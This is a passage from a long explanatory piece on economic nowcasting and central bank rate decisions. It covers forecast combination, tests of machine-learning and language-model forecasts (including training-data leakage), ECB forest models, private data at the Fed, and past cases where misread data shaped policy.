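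Before 2020, a seasonal model that used only past inflation beat this method at every horizon. After 2020, the method did better with its price details at nearly every horizon, especially long ones. The gains came mainly from the size and spread of price changes, and almost none from the share of prices that changed. This is a little surprising, because euro area shops repriced food much faster during the surge.

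A central bank can switch models in 2020 only if it knows at the time that it should. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the forecasts using Fixed Share, a method that shifts weight towards whichever model has performed best recently but keeps every model's weight above zero.

An invented example shows why the last part matters. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and each month the weight of the one that forecasts worse halves relative to the other's. After 20 months of forecasting worse, a model has less than a millionth of the total weight, and it would need 20 months of forecasting better to get back to half. Now suppose that every month the economist also takes 2% of the total weight and divides it equally between the two. The worse model's weight settles at about 2%, and if conditions change so that it forecasts better, its weight passes half in about six months. In calm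 years the combined forecast is slightly worse, because about 2% of the weight stays on the worse model.

In the British data, the combined forecast did about as well as the simple model before 2020 and better at all 24 horizons afterwards. The weight on the price details peaked in 2023, when inflation had already been high for some time, so the method adapted late even though it was designed to adapt.

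The Czech National Bank has compared a machine-learning model's GDP forecasts with those of its own economists in live use. Its governor described the results in a lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the model is a random forest of 1,000 simple models whose inputs include weekly data such as electricity use and truck traffic. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, and had the same data on the same day as the random forest. Since 2023, the average error in forecasting quarterly GDP growth has been 0.22 percentage points for the random forest and 0.21 for the economists.

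The design is good, but the comparison covers at most 15 quarters. With errors of this size, chance could move either average by about 0.04 points, so the test can't show which side is better. It does show that a single automatic model was not much worse than the whole forecasting process, in a period without a collapse like that of 2020. If the forest is one of the models the economists consult, that explains some of the agreement.

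### Language models that may know the answer

Testing a language model on past periods is harder because its training data may include what happened, a problem economists call leakage. Text from 2024 includes many articles about the inflation of 2022, so a model trained on it and asked to nowcast 2022 may recall the outcome instead of estimating it. The economist may not be able to tell, even from the model's written reasoning.

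Partial memorization of past figures is enough to spoil a test. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by 0.6 points without memorized data, but its test answers fall halfway between those estimates and the true figures. The typical error in the test is then 0.3 points. In live use, the true figure isn't in the training data, so the error returns to 0.6.

The Czech National Bank ran into this problem in its early 2025 test. For each quarter from 2019 onwards, its economists told OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2 to assume they had no later information and to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

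| Period | The bank's core model | Financial analysts | OpenAI o1 | Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable inflation | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| High inflation | 8.41 | 9.99 | 7.94 | 9.05 |
| Return to target | 0.50 | 2.31 | 1.81 | 3.45 |
| All three together | 5.48 | 6.63 | 5.28 | 6.19 |

o1 ranked first overall, but its lead depends on eight quarters in which every forecaster missed by about eight points or more. The core model clearly beat it while inflation was stable and again as inflation returned to target.

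The bank noted that o1 began to signal a further rise in inflation during 2021, when analysts expected a quick return to target. The test cannot show whether this reflected good forecasting or training on text written after the surge, because telling a model to ignore later events does not remove what it learned about them. The size of o1's errors shows that it was not simply reproducing the official figures, but even a slight influence from later text about soaring prices would be enough to produce a slightly higher forecast in 2021. The bank's economists also warned that the models work as black boxes and that their answers contain an element of randomness.

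Leakage is probably a smaller problem when the model only scores a text and does not have to produce a growth figure. *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, a European Central Bank paper by Sun and de Bondt, used ChatGPT to score how strong economic activity sounded in press releases about the purchasing managers' index. The scores improved nowcasts of euro area GDP even when the equation already included staff projections. They may still carry some hindsight, as Llama 3's labels for the Reddit posts may have done.

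One partial check is to compare a model's accuracy before and after the date its training data end. A sudden jump in errors at that date suggests leakage, unless the economy became harder to predict at the same time.

### Testing on figures that don't exist yet

The surest remedy is to collect the estimates before the official figure is released. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, did this for 16 US indicators, including GDP, the CPI, retail sales and unemployment, covering November 2025 to March 2026. They gave four 2025 language models web search and asked each for a new estimate every hour, from the last week of the month being measured until the official release.

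The answer did not exist yet, so no training data or web page could contain it. To confirm that the timing mattered, Zhao and colleagues let the models continue estimating for five days after a release. The estimates jumped to the published number almost at once.

A model with web search may copy a nowcast from the Atlanta Fed or a survey of economists. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it. A central bank would still need to watch for it, because a copied nowcast would look like independent support for the original.

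To put 16 different indicators on one scale, they used the reaction of share prices:

Implied move = β × (nowcast − consensus) ÷ usual size of a surprise

The consensus is the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists, and β is how much share prices have moved in the past for a normal-sized surprise in that indicator. The test then compared the implied move with the actual one, from five minutes before each release to 30 minutes after. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the consensus, and a positive score means it did better.

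OpenAI's GPT-5 scored +0.004, a tie with the professional consensus, without a team of economists or a model built for the purpose. The other three language models scored somewhat lower, and the smaller Qwen model did no better than a simple statistical model of each indicator's past. The language models were strongest on production and housing and weakest on prices and spending. The CPI, retail sales and the PCE price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

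A second measure simulated hourly one-dollar bets on the range in which each figure would fall. On GDP, three of the four language models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast but less than the New York Fed's. On the CPI, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast and the Bloomberg consensus beat all four.

The test provides less evidence than the number of bets suggests. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets in one GDP window, but a single official figure settled them all. The whole test included at most five monthly CPI figures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of releases and see no solution except to keep the test running.

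For a central bank, the weakness on consumer prices matters more than the overall tie. GPT-5's estimate of March 2026 inflation stayed around 2.7% until early April, then rose to about 3% on 8 April, when a report showed an unexpectedly large fall in American petrol stocks and the Fed published meeting minutes that warned of inflation risks. Zhao and colleagues see this as the model responding to news. The response also looks slow, because energy prices had jumped at the end of February and a nowcast using daily fuel prices would probably have moved weeks earlier.

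Two other designs built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested in July and August 2026. A single model with a financial-analysis tool scored −0.055, not significantly different from the −0.080 it scored without the tool. A team in which one copy of the model delegated work to a researcher and an independent checker scored +0.020. The team departed from the consensus by 0.26 units on average and the single model by 0.97, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62. The team got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the single model.

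Modest departures from the consensus help because a forecaster can break even while being right less often. Suppose the official figure turns out 0.6 above the consensus. A nowcast 0.3 above the consensus cuts the squared error from 0.36 to 0.09, while one 0.3 below raises it to 0.81. A forecaster who always departs by 0.3 must be right about 63% of the time to break even, compared with about 92% for departures of 1.0. The team was right 54% of the time, which falls short of both, so its small positive score probably came from being right on the releases with the largest surprises or the largest effect on share prices, or from luck.

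A live test of a language model over twelve CPI releases takes a year, and by then the developers will have replaced the model with a better one. A bank can get round this by logging the estimates of every new model from the day the model appears, alongside its staff's estimates. This tests the practice of using the latest model, which is closer to what the bank would do.

### The next break

If a nowcast beats a strong benchmark in each period separately, using only the data available at the time, it deserves some trust in conditions like those of the test. How much depends on the number of months tested. Suppose a nowcast has run for 48 months, the length of the Austrian trial, without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 6% a month, or about one failure every year and a half. At higher rates, the chance of 48 months without a serious failure would be less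 than 5%.

Even that calculation assumes that future months will resemble the ones in the test, which by definition is untrue after a structural break. The Austrian index performed well during a surge in food prices. That is good evidence of how it would perform in another such surge, but little evidence of how it would perform in a lockdown that empties half the shops. The British result is a stronger warning, because a bank that had tested its models on data up to 2019 and kept the best one would have discarded the price details just before they became useful.

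Economists can at least test a nowcast against particular failures. They can delete the largest retailer from the data for two weeks, freeze a category's prices as if its shops had closed, or add a shock five times larger than any in the sample, and record how far the nowcast moves and whether its uncertainty bands widen. Seven retailers supplied the Austrian food prices, so rerunning the index without each one in turn would show how much the result depends on a single chain's website.

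## Deciding how much weight a nowcast gets in a rate decision

Good test results do not determine how much a nowcast should influence an interest rate decision. Staff combine the model's estimate with other evidence before a committee votes, and members then add their own judgement. Central banks publish the decision and the reasons for it, but not how much weight each piece of evidence received.

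### From the model to the committee

Staff begin with a baseline, the path they think inflation and output will most likely follow over the next two or three years. The nowcast is the starting point of that path. Staff then assess the risks, meaning how likely inflation and output are to end up well above or below the baseline. Senior officials present the baseline and the risks to the committee, whose members discuss them, vote and publish their reasons.

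The Federal Reserve's minutes for January 2026 show staff supplementing a nowcast with judgement. The latest official figure for PCE inflation was November's 2.8%. Staff used the December CPI, which was already out, to estimate December's PCE inflation at 2.9%. They thought data-collection problems during the autumn shutdown had probably held down the price indices in November and December. They also thought inflation was more likely to exceed their forecast than to fall short of it, because it had been above 2% since early 2021.

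At the same meeting, the manager of the Fed's market operations reported that investors' near-term inflation compensation had fallen, partly because recent CPI readings were lower than expected. If collection problems had lowered those readings, they had also helped lower inflation compensation, and a member who treated the two as separate signs of easing inflation would have counted the same error twice.

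ECB staff produce a full projection once a quarter. Executive Board members, who run the bank day to day, open each monetary policy meeting with presentations. Isabel Schnabel spoke first, on financial markets, according to the ECB's account, *Meeting of 10-11 September 2025* (2025), which the bank published four weeks after the meeting.

The published reasons for a rate decision are general. Funds Society's *ECB raises interest rates by 25 basis points* reports that when the ECB raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point in 2026, it said its decisions would depend on the inflation outlook and the risks around it, underlying inflation, and how strongly its policy was working. Nobody outside the bank could tell from these reasons how much weight any one model had.

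### How the ECB reads its forest model

ECB staff use their quantile regression forest, which has been in the toolkit since the end of 2022, to forecast short-term inflation and to judge the risks around the baseline. To judge the risks, they compare the staff projection with the range between the forest's 16th and 84th percentiles, which should contain the outcome about 68% of the time. According to Arce and colleagues, who include the model's developers, a projection in the lower part of this range, or below it, carries an upside risk.

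Suppose the forest's median for core inflation is 2.4%, its range is 2.1–2.7%, and its errors follow a bell curve.

| Staff projection | Chance of higher inflation, according to the forest | How staff would read it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 50% | No particular risk |
| 2.25% | 69% | Mild upside risk |
| 2.1% | 84% | Upside risk |
| 1.9% | 95% | Strong upside risk |
| 2.7% | 16% | Downside risk |

When the projection falls at the edge of the range, that is a reason to ask what information the staff have that the forest lacks, but staff don't have to change the projection. They may know, for example, that a tax cut will lower prices by 0.3% next month. If the forest doesn't include that information, a projection 0.3 points below its median is right, and the apparent upside risk is false.

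Arce and colleagues report that in the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the forest's range for core inflation lay mostly or entirely above the staff projection, and inflation turned out 20 basis points higher than projected. The projection was closer to the outcome when it was nearer the middle of the range.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. It covers four quarters, and the people reporting it work on the model or in the department that uses it. Tossing a coin each quarter to decide whether to signal a risk would match all four outcomes one time in 16. The forest also had newer data than the projection in one of its runs. Staff ran it for the first quarter of 2025 on 17 October, 29 November and 28 January, while the projection used information up to 29 November. The January run therefore had two extra months of data, and only the first two runs are a fair test of whether the forest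 could have warned the staff.

Agreement between a model's forecast and the official projection gives a rate-setting committee little new information. In *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (2025), a set of slides, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes report that the forest's forecasts are strongly correlated with the official projections. They suggest that staff judgement may already capture some of the non-linear effects that the forest was built to find.

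In a public talk on 13 May, the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, showed the forest's estimates beside other forecasts. One chart in his slides, *Outlook for the euro area economy* (2026), puts the forest's median and ranges next to the staff projections, the Consensus survey of forecasters and inflation fixings. The slides carry the date of the Governing Council's April meeting in their margins, so members had probably seen a similar chart. The forecasts in it use information from very different dates. The projections used energy prices up to 11 March, the survey was from 16 April, the forest had 39% of April's data, and the fixings were one day old. Much of any gap between the projections and the fixings would therefore reflect two months of war news rather than disagreement about how the economy works.

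*Macro-at-Risk in the euro area*, by Chahad, Mogliani and colleagues, describes a different way to combine a model with a projection, which is to shift the model's whole distribution so that its most likely value equals the staff figure. Suppose the model's most likely value is 2.4%, with a range of 2.0–3.2%, and staff project 2.1%. The shifted range is about 1.7–2.9%, which still reaches twice as far above the centre as below it. The staff set the centre, and the model supplies only the shape of the risks. This suits a bank that trusts its staff more than its models on the central figure, but it discards the warning contained in any gap between the forest's central figure and the staff's.

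Chahad and colleagues report that their method pointed to upside risks around the December 2022 projections, and that later forecast errors confirmed this. That is true of core inflation, which averaged 4.9% in 2023 against a projection of 4.2%. But overall inflation averaged 5.4%, below the staff projection of 6.3%.

The Council does not automatically adopt the model's view of the risks. At its December 2025 meeting, most members thought the risks to inflation were two-sided, some saw them as tilted downwards and only a few as tilted upwards, according to investingLive's summary of the meeting account. The forest had been signalling an upside risk for that quarter. But the members were mainly judging inflation over the following two or three years, and a warning about one quarter's core inflation has limited bearing on that.

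### Private data at the Fed

The Fed has no single model with a comparable public record, but its officials have long used private data to check or replace official figures. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, listed examples in *Private Canaries* (2026), her slides replying to a report of the same name. In November 2000, four months before a recession began, William Poole of the St. Louis Fed told the rate-setting committee that a contact at FedEx had noticed lighter packages and a shift from air to ground delivery.

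In April 2020, private data was well ahead of official data. The jobs report published on 3 April showed a loss of only 700,000 jobs in March, because the survey asks about the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and most lockdowns began later. Fed staff had weekly records from ADP, a payroll processor, and used them in the briefing book that committee members received on 17 April, three weeks before the official April figures showed the collapse in employment. Staff counted people who had received a pay cheque separately from those still on the books but unpaid, because firms were sending workers home on unpaid leave.

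Officials also followed restaurant bookings from OpenTable and a spending tracker from Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard. A former Fed economist on loan to the White House recalls in Advisor Perspectives (2026) that staff there used mobile-phone tower traffic, payroll scheduling services and card transactions. The Fed had already cut its interest rate to nearly zero on 15 March, so these data did not affect that decision, but they helped officials judge how large the emergency was and how much other support the economy needed.

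In 2022 the useful private data were rents. The property website Zillow tracks the rents landlords ask of new tenants, while the CPI covers all tenants, most of whom are partway through a lease. Suppose every lease lasts a year, renewals are spread evenly over the year, and asking rents rise by 12% over twelve months and then stop. When they stop, the average rent tenants pay is 6.5% higher than a year earlier. Six months later the year-on-year increase is 8.8%, although asking rents haven't moved.

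Zillow's figures therefore helped the Fed forecast official rent inflation. They would have made a poor nowcast of the CPI, because putting asking rents straight into the index would have made estimated inflation rise and fall too early. Housing is about a third of the American CPI, so the error would have been large.

The autumn 2025 shutdown was a harder test because the Fed was changing rates at the time. The shutdown lasted 43 days, as stayathomemacro noted in *The Future of Data*, and the Fed cut its rate by a quarter point in October and again in December. Daly lists three sources that filled the gap in official data: ADP for employment, the job-advertisement site Indeed for hiring, and PriceStats for inflation. They did not replace the official data equally well. PriceStats could show whether prices of goods sold online were rising faster, but it provided little information about rents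 or medical care.

### The "Private Canaries" report

The report Daly was answering looked at whether such data would help in ordinary times too. Five economists presented it in March 2026 at the US Monetary Policy Forum, an annual conference in New York. They combined official figures with ADP's payrolls, JPMorgan's current-account records and retirement-account data from the investment company Vanguard. According to Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed* (2026), the combined data better predicted the first official estimate of monthly job growth, the revised figure two months later, and job growth six months ahead. They also helped predict consumer inflation.

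Pooling works because the sources have different errors. If the official job figure and a private one each have a typical error of 80,000, the average of the two has a typical error of about 57,000 if the errors are unrelated and about 69,000 if they have a correlation of 0.5. The economists think that private data add the most information about small firms and low-paid workers, whom government surveys cover less well.

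The report's main case is the summer of 2025. The first official figures showed strong hiring in May and June, while ADP's had been weakening since the spring. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, cited ADP when he voted for a cut on 30 July, but the committee held its rate. Two days later, the official statisticians cut their count of jobs added in those two months by 258,000, and the Fed lowered its rate in September. According to ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026), the report found that private data might have justified a 25-basis-point cut earlier.

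There are reasons to discount this a little. Chicago Booth's *2026 US Monetary Policy Forum* (2026) lists ADP, Vanguard and JPMorgan, which supplied the data, among the five economists' employers. The economists also chose the summer of 2025 knowing how the official figures had been revised. Daly showed that ADP's estimate of private employment has a correlation of 0.98 with the official one, yet the two differed by 3 million jobs in January 2026. The high correlation mostly reflects a shared upward trend, as it does for the Reddit index and the level of the CPI.

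The private firms' customers also don't represent the country. In an earlier presentation, Greig, the Vanguard economist among the five, noted that a third of working-age families have no retirement plan and that manufacturers are over-represented in Vanguard's data. She also listed reasons firms don't want to share data, including privacy and contracts. A central bank that relied on one supplier could lose its indicator at short notice.

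Daly agreed that private data complement official statistics, but pointed out that much more than the labour market was uncertain in 2025. A more accurate job count would not have settled committee members' disagreements about inflation or the long-run interest rate. In June that year, their forecasts of 2025 inflation ranged from 2.5% to 3.3%, and their estimates of the long-run rate from 2.5% to 3.9%.

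Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, gave the other reply. In *Discussion Points on "Private Canaries"* (2026), she compared the evidence to a mosaic with many missing tiles and warned against "shiny objects". In her view, the most valuable data show when the economy is turning, and with only 12 recessions since 1950, that requires long official series. An indicator that starts in 2010 covers only one recession, the unusual one of 2020. Paulson also suggested that officials explain which data matter to them and why, since markets may disagree with the Fed only because they weight the same figures differently.

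The Fed is now reviewing the question. Raj Chetty, whose research group built the spending tracker used in 2020, is helping lead Warsh's task force on data. According to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026), Warsh hoped for recommendations by the end of the year, and the most important ones would probably need his colleagues' approval.

### How strongly to respond

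A simple rule shows what a nowcast error could do to interest rates. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula that roughly described the Fed's behaviour at the time. With a 2% inflation target, it is:

Interest rate = long-run rate + 1.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

If the long-run rate is 3%, inflation is 3% and the output gap is zero, the rule gives 4.5%. If the nowcast wrongly puts inflation at 3.5%, the rule gives 5.25%. The 0.5-point error moves the rate by 0.75 points, or three of the quarter-point steps central banks usually take. The Irish model's typical error in 2025 would have moved the rate by 0.2 points, and its typical error in 2023 by 0.8 points.

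No central bank follows the rule mechanically, and most change rates gradually. Suppose a committee moves its rate a fifth of the way to the rule's rate at each meeting. An inflation error that lasts for one meeting then moves the rate by 0.15 percentage points, while one that lasts for four meetings moves it by 0.44. Official inflation figures correct most nowcast errors within weeks, so moving gradually gives a committee some protection from them. Errors in the output gap can last for years, because no statistical office publishes the true gap.

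Suppose the true output gap typically varies by 2 points and staff measure it with a typical error of 1.5. The share of a raw reading that is signal is:

2² ÷ (2² + 1.5²) = 4 ÷ 6.25 = 0.64

If the raw reading is −3%, the best estimate of the gap is 0.64 × −3%, or −1.92%. With a coefficient of 0.5, the rule then lowers the interest rate by 0.96 percentage points, instead of the 1.5 points it would with the raw reading. A committee would get the same answer by applying a coefficient of 0.32 to the raw reading.

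Lars Svensson and Michael Woodford generalised this in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy* (2003). In the kind of model they studied, a central bank should respond to its best estimate of the economy as strongly as it would if it knew the truth. It should respond less to a noisy indicator, but only because the indicator moves that estimate less.

The practical danger is that a committee discounts the same index twice. In the earlier worked update, a scraped-price index raised the nowcast from 2.2% to 2.42%. That increase already allows for the index's errors, because the filter gave it a weight of 0.36. Under the Taylor rule, the extra 0.22 points imply a rate 0.33 points higher. A committee that heard the index was unreliable and applied the 0.36 again would raise the rate by only 0.12 points. Members therefore need to know whether staff are showing them a raw indicator or an estimate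 that already allows for its errors.

The result also depends on estimating the error size correctly. If staff measure the output gap with a typical error of 2.5 points instead of 1.5, only 39% of the reading is signal, and its coefficient should be about 0.20.

Svensson and Woodford assumed that misses above and below target are equally bad, that large misses are disproportionately worse, and that the bank knows how its policy works. William Brainard had shown in 1967 that uncertainty about the effect of policy can justify a smaller rate change. Suppose a one-point rate rise lowers inflation by 0.5 points on average, but the effect has a standard deviation of 0.25. With inflation one point too high, a bank certain of the average effect would raise its rate by 2 points. A bank that allowed for the uncertainty would raise it by 1.6 points, because a bigger move also makes the outcome less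 predictable.

Lopsided risks can justify a larger response. On Svensson and Woodford's assumptions, the best estimate is the mean of the possible outcomes. In the earlier example of a forest's leaf, the median was 2.15% but the mean was 2.32%, because the highest values were far above the rest. That difference would change the interest rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the committee also fears that high inflation would change people's expectations in a way that low inflation would not, it has reason to respond even more strongly. This is the main argument for giving a committee a risk assessment like the ECB's along with the central projection.

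### The cost of waiting

Uncertainty is often given as a reason to leave rates alone until more data arrive. But leaving them alone is also a decision, and it may be the wrong one. A committee should act when the probability that a move is needed, p, is high enough:

p > cost of a needless move ÷ (cost of a needless move + cost of a delay)

If a needless move and a delay would do equal harm, the committee should act when the probability that a move is needed exceeds 50%. If a needless move would do three times as much harm as a delay, perhaps because reversing it would damage the bank's credibility, the threshold is 75%. A warning that is 70% likely to be right would justify a move in the first case but not in the second.

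ECB officials had a version of this argument in 2026, at the last meeting before September. The Council left rates unchanged until it could make a full assessment with new projections. According to Continuum Economics' *ECB Account*, some members would not have opposed an immediate rise because they thought it was unlikely to prove unnecessary. They were in effect arguing that p was already above the threshold.

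Waiting is worth more when the missing information will arrive soon. A member who distrusted the nowcast at the ECB's March 2026 meeting had an official figure twelve days later. By contrast, American statisticians revise the monthly employment figure twice and then check it against a near-complete count of jobs, a process that takes more than a year, according to Reuters. A committee that decided in the summer of 2025 to wait for the final number would have been setting policy with data more than a year old.

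The delay that "Private Canaries" identified lasted only seven weeks, from the July meeting until the Fed cut rates. Borrowers paid an extra quarter point during that time, equivalent to about 0.03 points over a year. Repeated delays have a much larger effect, because a committee that postpones a necessary quarter-point move at each of four meetings in a row ends up a full point behind.

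## Cases in which a wrong reading reached a rate decision

Nowcasts and first official figures are often wrong, and most of their errors never affect an interest rate. An economist who argues that a wrong figure misled a committee has to show three things:

1. The reading was wrong when members used it.
2. Members relied on it, according to their minutes, transcripts or public statements.
3. With the right figure, they would probably have decided differently.

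Some well-known errors do not count as cases of a wrong reading reaching a rate decision. GDPNow's estimate was far too low in early 2025, but the Fed's staff discounted it. Argentina's official inflation rate was false, but the government had taken over the institute that published it, so the figures probably misled the public more than the officials.

The first condition also excludes part of many forecast errors. An economist forecasting inflation in November 2021 could not have known that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022, so whatever the war added to inflation does not count as a wrong reading. The third condition is the hardest to meet because nobody can rerun the meeting with better data. The best evidence is usually the other reasons members gave, how close the vote was, and how much the correct figure would have changed the rate implied by a simple policy rule.

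### The United States in the 1970s

American inflation passed 10% in 1974 and again at the end of the decade, and most later accounts conclude that the Fed had kept interest rates too low. In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed's Board, showed that the figures policymakers had at the time were an important cause of the low rates. According to Giannone and Primiceri, in *How real-time data misled policymakers during the post-COVID recovery*, those figures consistently understated economic activity and overstated slack, or spare capacity.

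Much of the error was in potential output, the level the economy can sustain without rising inflation. Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, and economists took years to recognise that the slowdown would last. Suppose growth in potential output slows from 4% a year to 3% and nobody notices. After five years, economists will overstate potential output by about 5%. If output is at its potential, they will report an output gap of −5%. The Taylor rule lowers the interest rate by half a point for each point that output is below potential, so the rate would be 2.5 points too low.

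Even an exact nowcast of GDP would not have solved this problem, because the output gap also depends on trend output, which economists can measure well only in retrospect.

Economists have disputed Orphanides's account. Taylor argued that serious analysts in the 1970s did not trust the official estimates of potential output, which had become political. If he is right, the case is weak evidence that policymakers relied on a wrong reading. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler blamed the Fed's response to inflation. They estimated in 2000 that before 1979 the Fed raised its rate by only about 0.8 points for each extra point of expected inflation, so a rise in expected inflation made borrowing cheaper after allowing for inflation. Other accounts stress political pressure, or a belief at the Fed that monetary policy could do little about inflation driven by wages and oil.

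In his 2004 paper, Orphanides answered the second objection by re-estimating the Fed's behaviour with its own forecasts from the time. On that evidence, the Fed had responded to expected inflation about as strongly before 1979 as after it. The main difference was that before 1979 it had responded more strongly to the output gap, which it was measuring badly.

The 1970s remain the strongest case, judged by the size and duration of the error. The Fed's staff used a wrong estimate of the output gap in their forecasts. A less negative estimate would probably have led to higher rates, though politics and beliefs about inflation might have kept them too low anyway.

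### First GDP figures after the pandemic

Giannone and Primiceri think something similar happened after Covid-19. They compared forecasts of GDP and inflation from 2020 onwards with the first official figures and the latest revised ones. They used the ECB's projections for the euro area and a survey of professional forecasters for the United States, because the Fed doesn't publish its staff forecasts until five years later.

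The GDP forecasts looked fairly accurate against the first official figures but were consistently too low against the revised ones. Statisticians had initially underestimated the recovery, so neither forecasters nor policymakers saw how far the forecasts had missed.

The revisions also changed the apparent cause of inflation. Strong demand tends to push growth and inflation up together, whereas a supply problem, such as a shortage of computer chips, raises inflation and lowers growth. Suppose forecasters expect growth of 4% and inflation of 2%, and inflation turns out to be 4%. If the first growth figure is 3.8%, the surprise looks like a supply problem. If statisticians later revise growth to 5.5%, the same surprise looks like strong demand. Central banks often tolerate a temporary rise in inflation that comes from supply, but usually raise rates when demand is too strong.

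The OECD, which advises its 38 mostly rich member countries on economic policy, has reviewed its own record. *Macroeconomic policies and OECD policy advice during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Koelle, Kwak and Brunnengräber, 2026) compares the figures OECD economists had in 2020 and 2021 with those available in 2024 or later.

| Figure | Early data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in the third quarter of 2020, average OECD country (before the pandemic = 100) | 94.8 | 96.2 |
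| GDP in the first quarter of 2021, same measure | About 97 | Above 99 |
| Growth in the first quarter of 2021, average country, annual rate | A little over 2.5% | 5% |
| The same, Slovenia | 6% | 18.1% |
| The same, Costa Rica | 4.4% | 16.6% |

The OECD overestimated slack in 33 of the 38 countries for the first half of 2021. Most of the error came from estimates of GDP, whereas in the 1970s the main problem was estimates of potential output. The revisions that revealed the error took more than two years.

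The unemployment rate would normally have helped to correct the misreading, because it tends to fall as slack disappears. But governments had paid firms to keep workers on during lockdowns, so unemployment did not move with output as it usually does. Koelle and colleagues found that its correlation with the output gap had dropped to roughly zero.

The OECD's reliance on slack in its policy advice is unusually clear. In its May 2021 outlook, it repeatedly cited slack as a reason to keep policy loose and expected "sizeable spare capacity" to prevent a lasting rise in inflation. It advised 17 of the 21 central banks it covered to leave policy unchanged, and the first it advised to tighten was Iceland's. By December 2021 it was advising most of them to tighten, though not the ECB. Koelle and colleagues conclude that a better estimate of the output gap "might have conceivably" led the OECD to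 reconsider earlier.

The OECD gives advice but does not set interest rates, so the evidence that wrong readings affected central banks' decisions is less direct. Giannone and Primiceri say only that misperceptions of slack probably played a role in policy choices. They add that tolerating higher inflation may still have been reasonable in exchange for a faster recovery.

Better GDP figures might also not have changed interest rates in early 2021. For a central bank with a long-run rate of 1.5%, inflation at 2% and a measured output gap of −6%, the Taylor rule gives a rate of −1.5%. If the true gap is −4%, the rule gives −0.5%, which was already the ECB's deposit rate. Correcting the two-point error would have left the rate unchanged, though it might have led the ECB to buy fewer bonds under its pandemic programme.

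By the end of 2021 the rule would have implied much higher rates. With inflation at 4%, the excess over the 2% target adds three points to the rule's rate, while correcting a two-point error in the gap adds only one. How long members expected high inflation to last mattered more than the error in the gap.

#### Demand or supply

The argument about GDP revisions is strongest if demand caused most of the inflation, and economists disagree about that. Lansing (2025), in *Demand versus Supply*, a San Francisco Fed paper, finds that demand dominated American inflation from February 2020 onwards. He used two models, which gave similar results. One measures demand by job vacancies per unemployed worker and supply by an index of pressure on global supply chains. The other uses an existing division of price changes into those driven by demand and those driven by supply.

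The OECD estimated in 2022 that demand and supply had each caused about half of the rise in inflation across its members in 2020 and 2021. For the euro area, Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026) blame supply problems that forecasters had underestimated, especially in energy. In *Learning from misses*, a post on the ECB's blog, they sorted the ECB's one-year-ahead forecast errors since 2000, leaving out 2020, by whether the growth and inflation forecasts had missed in the same direction. About 55 errors pointed to supply and about 45 to demand. That count covers 25 years, so it is weak evidence about 2021, but a small model of the same errors also attributed them mostly to supply and energy.

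Both sides could be right, one about the United States and the other about Europe. Government payments to households were larger in the United States, and Europe depended more on Russian gas. The misleading GDP figures would then have mattered more for the Fed than for the ECB.

### Forecasts that expected inflation to fall back

Central banks generally knew roughly how high inflation was in 2021. Their larger error was to expect it to fall quickly. The OECD's December 2021 projection of that year's average inflation was close to the final figure, because most of the monthly figures were already out. But the OECD assumed that inflation in the median member country had peaked at October's rate of about 4.5% and would return to 2% within a year. By December the median rate was already 5.4%.

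In many forecasting models, this year's inflation hardly affects next year's forecast. Suppose a model assumes that inflation returns to an average of 2%, with 80% of any gap remaining after each month. If inflation is now 5%, the forecast for a year ahead is 2.2%. If the nowcast had wrongly put inflation at 4%, the forecast would have been 2.1%, so a one-point error in the nowcast changes the forecast by less than 0.1 points. If inflation instead stays at 5%, the forecast is 2.8 points too low even with a correct nowcast.

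Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, by Jennifer Castle and David Hendry, identifies shifts of this kind in the long-run average as a main cause of large, repeated forecast errors. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, for example, the British government's forecasters kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its old rate, but for years it did not. Replacing the old trend with one estimated from very recent data cut the typical error from 3.63 to 1.21.

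That remedy makes forecasts worse when a shock turns out to be temporary. In late 2022, when inflation was about to fall, a model that took its average from recent inflation would have predicted that it would stay high.

Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, studied the International Monetary Fund's forecasts from the start of 2021 to the third quarter of 2022. The forecasts were biased, and the bias grew before it shrank. Forecasters also revised too little when new data came in. Looking back at 2021, Koch and Noureldin suggest that the causes were a stronger recovery in demand than expected, pressure from that demand on supply chains, the earlier switch in spending from services to goods, and a shortage of workers.

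Koch and Noureldin also found that forecasts of core inflation missed by more in rich countries whose governments had announced larger support packages in 2020. Forecasters knew the size of those packages, so they could have used the information better. But the result depends on a few large economies, and Koch and Noureldin warn against reading too much into it.

#### The Fed's promise in September 2020

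The Fed released the transcripts of its 2020 meetings in January 2026, and the September meeting is the most relevant. Inflation was 1.3%, and policymakers' median forecast was that it would reach 2% only in 2023, according to MEXC's news summary *Fed transcripts show Powell pushed hard in September 2020* (2026). The committee promised to keep its interest rate near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to exceed it for a time. Powell pressed for the promise, while several officials worried that it could limit the Fed's later choices.

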